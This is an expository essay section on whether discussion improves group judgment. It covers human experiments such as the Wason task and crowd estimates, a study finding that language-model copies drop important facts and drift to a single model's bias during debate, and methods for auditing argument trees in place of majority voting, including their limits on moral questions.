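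### Discussion before the vote

Discussion lets voters share evidence and correct one another's mistakes, but it can also make them all repeat the same mistake. Suppose nine independent voters are each right 60% of the time, so their majority is right 73% of the time. If discussion makes each voter right 70% of the time and their errors stay independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time. If discussion improves each voter by the same amount but also makes them always agree, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, which is less often than before the discussion.

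Experiments with people have found both benefits and harms from discussion. Some of the best results come from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task, in which people choose the cards that could show a rule to be false. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups that discussed the puzzle. People often struggle to find the solution but can recognise a good explanation of it, so one person with the right argument can persuade the others.

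Discussion can also improve numerical estimates. In a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, more than 5,000 people at a live event answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. The groups worked separately, so a mistake in one could not spread to the rest. However, Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found crowds less accurate when their members can communicate, presumably because their errors are no longer independent.

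These benefits may not carry over to contested moral questions. The solution to the Wason task is easy to demonstrate, but opponents can reject a moral argument by denying a premise. People may also defer to whoever speaks most confidently. Researchers can observe whether a moral discussion changes people's minds or produces agreement, but not whether it brings them closer to the truth.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much information survives when language models discuss a case. They used 710 personal conflicts from Reddit on which people had disagreed and 1,044 news articles on public issues. They divided each case into short factual statements and used GPT-5 to identify those whose omission could change how someone judged the case. Several copies of a model then discussed the case for three rounds. Each copy began with only some of the facts and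 an assigned answer of yes or no.

The models mentioned fewer and fewer of the facts as they moved towards agreement. When every copy could read every other copy's replies, GPT-4.1's final statements about the Reddit conflicts omitted 54% of the important facts, compared with 23% for Gemini 3 and 22% for Qwen 3.5. The losses were larger for the news articles, reaching 72% for GPT-4.1 when its copies passed messages along a chain or through a tree. Discussion seems to have caused much of the loss. GPT-4.1 omitted 68% of the important facts after a full discussion of the news, but only 19% after three rounds in which the copies couldn't see one another's replies.

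A fact missing from the final statement may still have been part of the reasoning, and any good summary leaves things out. Wan and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 to judge whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the original case. It classified them as misleading in 64.5% of the Reddit conflicts, even when the facts from all the copies were combined. This result depends on one model's judgment, and the people who checked the labels for important facts agreed with one another only moderately.

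After discussion, the group's majority often gave the same answer as a single copy of the model working alone. On the Reddit conflicts, this happened 66% to 76% of the time, even though the researchers had assigned the copies different starting positions. If a model is biased on a moral question, a discussion among its copies may therefore return to that bias and make it look like the product of debate.

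Wan and colleagues also tested uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After a group discussion, the verdict was wrong in 19.2% of them. This shows that discussion can spoil a correct judgment, but not that it makes models less accurate overall, because the test left out cases where the group could have corrected the single model's mistake. The group's members also started with incomplete facts and assigned positions, which could have caused some of the errors.

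Groups of different models lost less information. On the news articles, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT models. Telling the models to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. Wan and colleagues suggest having models keep a shared record of the evidence. An organiser could also collect everyone's verdict before the discussion and run several separate groups to see whether they reach the same view independently.

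### Judging arguments instead of counting answers

A minority can have the better argument, so some researchers examine the reasoning behind each answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes a method called AgentAuditor, which breaks several models' arguments into steps and merges steps with the same meaning. The result is a tree that branches wherever the arguments diverge. At each branch, another model compares the next few steps on each side and chooses the better side. It checks for factual and logical errors, violations of the problem's conditions, unsupported assumptions and unnecessary steps.

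Across four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, AgentAuditor was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting. It was most useful when the majority was wrong but at least one model had the right answer. It found the right answer in 65% of those cases on school mathematics problems and 82% on competition problems. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept that answer in 97% and 92% of cases, respectively. These experiments used small models, and the gains shrank as the models improved.

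An auditor that chooses among existing arguments can't help if all of them are wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled three open models 16 times on each of 150 competition mathematics problems. When the majority answer was wrong, the correct answer appeared in the sample only 43% of the time.

Ma and Zhang then looked for good reasons to overrule the majority. They generated eight more answers in various ways and replaced the majority answer if enough of the new ones agreed on something else. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Having the model write and run computer programs worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected about 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Asking a more accurate model also corrected errors, but the combination was no better than the more accurate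 model alone.

AgentAuditor's developers also relied on known answers. They trained the auditor on pairs of arguments in which one led to the correct answer and the other didn't, so that it would learn to ignore how many models supported each side. An auditor trained this way on factory farming would learn to prefer whichever side the developer had labelled correct. Without this training, the auditor's existing moral leanings would decide the disputed steps, so one model's verdict would in effect replace the panel's.

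Some of the checks still work in ethics. Suppose several arguments share the premise that buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, but differ after that. In one, the next step is that chickens can't feel pain, which an auditor can compare with the scientific evidence. In another, the next step is that eating meat is permissible because it is natural, and an auditor can point out that this doesn't follow without a further premise. In a third, the next step is that animals' suffering matters less than people's because animals can't reason about morality, and neither science nor logic settles whether that is true.

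For claims like the third, philosophers often test whether a principle has implications that its supporters reject. For example, babies can't reason about morality either, but few people think their suffering matters less. Someone who holds the principle could accept this implication, revise the principle or give it up. John Rawls called the goal of such adjustments *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together. An auditor could help by finding difficult cases and checking whether each side treats them consistently.

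Consistency is a weaker test than a known answer, because people can reach different views that are each consistent. One person might decide that all suffering matters equally, and another that being human matters in itself. An audit can remove arguments that rest on factual errors or faulty logic and identify the premise on which the remaining arguments differ.
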